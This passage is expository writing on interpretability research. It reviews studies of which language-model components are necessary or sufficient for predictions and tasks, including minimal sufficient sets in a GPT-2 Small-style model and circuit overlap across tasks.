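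Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison for ordinary fine-tuning. They measured which parts of Llama-3.1-8B and of a version trained on medical text contributed directly to choosing definitions of medical terms. The same four parts ranked highest in both models, and removing the parts chosen from one model damaged the other about as much as removing its own. The medical training seems to have changed how strongly existing parts contribute without moving the function elsewhere. But Keng and Sun measured only direct contributions, and training did not have to replace a missing part in either model.

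### Enough for one prediction, or needed for all text?

A set of parts is sufficient for a prediction if the model still makes it with only those parts working. The set is necessary if removing it changes the prediction. In the example with duplicate heads, either head is sufficient, but neither is necessary by itself.

Oskin studied a model with the design of GPT-2 Small, which has 46,080 components, each a single feed-forward neuron or a single entry of an attention head's output. For the typical confident prediction, 53 components supply 90 per cent of the predicted token's net score. Removing the 13 largest contributors changes the prediction, but 8 components are enough to reproduce it.

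To find a sufficient set, Oskin's program starts with the largest contributors and sets all other components at that token's position to zero. If the prediction changes, the program finds the remaining component whose output has fallen most and restores the components that supply its input. Once the original prediction returns, the program discards every component it can remove without changing the prediction again. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the prediction in 115 cases, and the eight largest contributors did so in only 7 per cent. A sufficient set can be smaller than a necessary one because setting everything else to zero also removes support for rival tokens.

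The eight components don't form a complete miniature model, because all the other positions in the text still use the full model, and attention can bring in information computed there by thousands of other components. They also aren't the only sufficient set. When the search started from random components, it usually found a different one, and in a fifth of cases the two sets shared no components.

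Different predictions also use different components. Over 1.5 million predictions, 86 per cent of all components belonged at least once to the group that supplies 90 per cent of a token's score. The main contributors to the current token also aren't enough to predict later tokens well. When Oskin kept only those contributors at one position, the loss on the next 16 tokens rose by 0.090 nats, compared with 0.071 for an equally large random set. The result therefore doesn't show that the other 46,072 components can be deleted.

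A stricter test is whether the parts that remain are sufficient for a whole task. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers as programs and removed operations, replacing some of the missing inputs with constants. A shortened program had to match the original model's predictions on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This method often produced short, readable programs for models that could handle texts longer than those in training, but it failed for models that could not.

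A part that is necessary for one task may also be necessary for many others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these parts did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type. But when the parts were chosen with one method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly because they contained the same feed-forward layers.

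Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but less consistent across examples. The neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of those that mattered in a typical example. Removing a random set of equal size shows whether the chosen parts matter more than others, but only tests on unrelated tasks can show whether their role is specific to the task.
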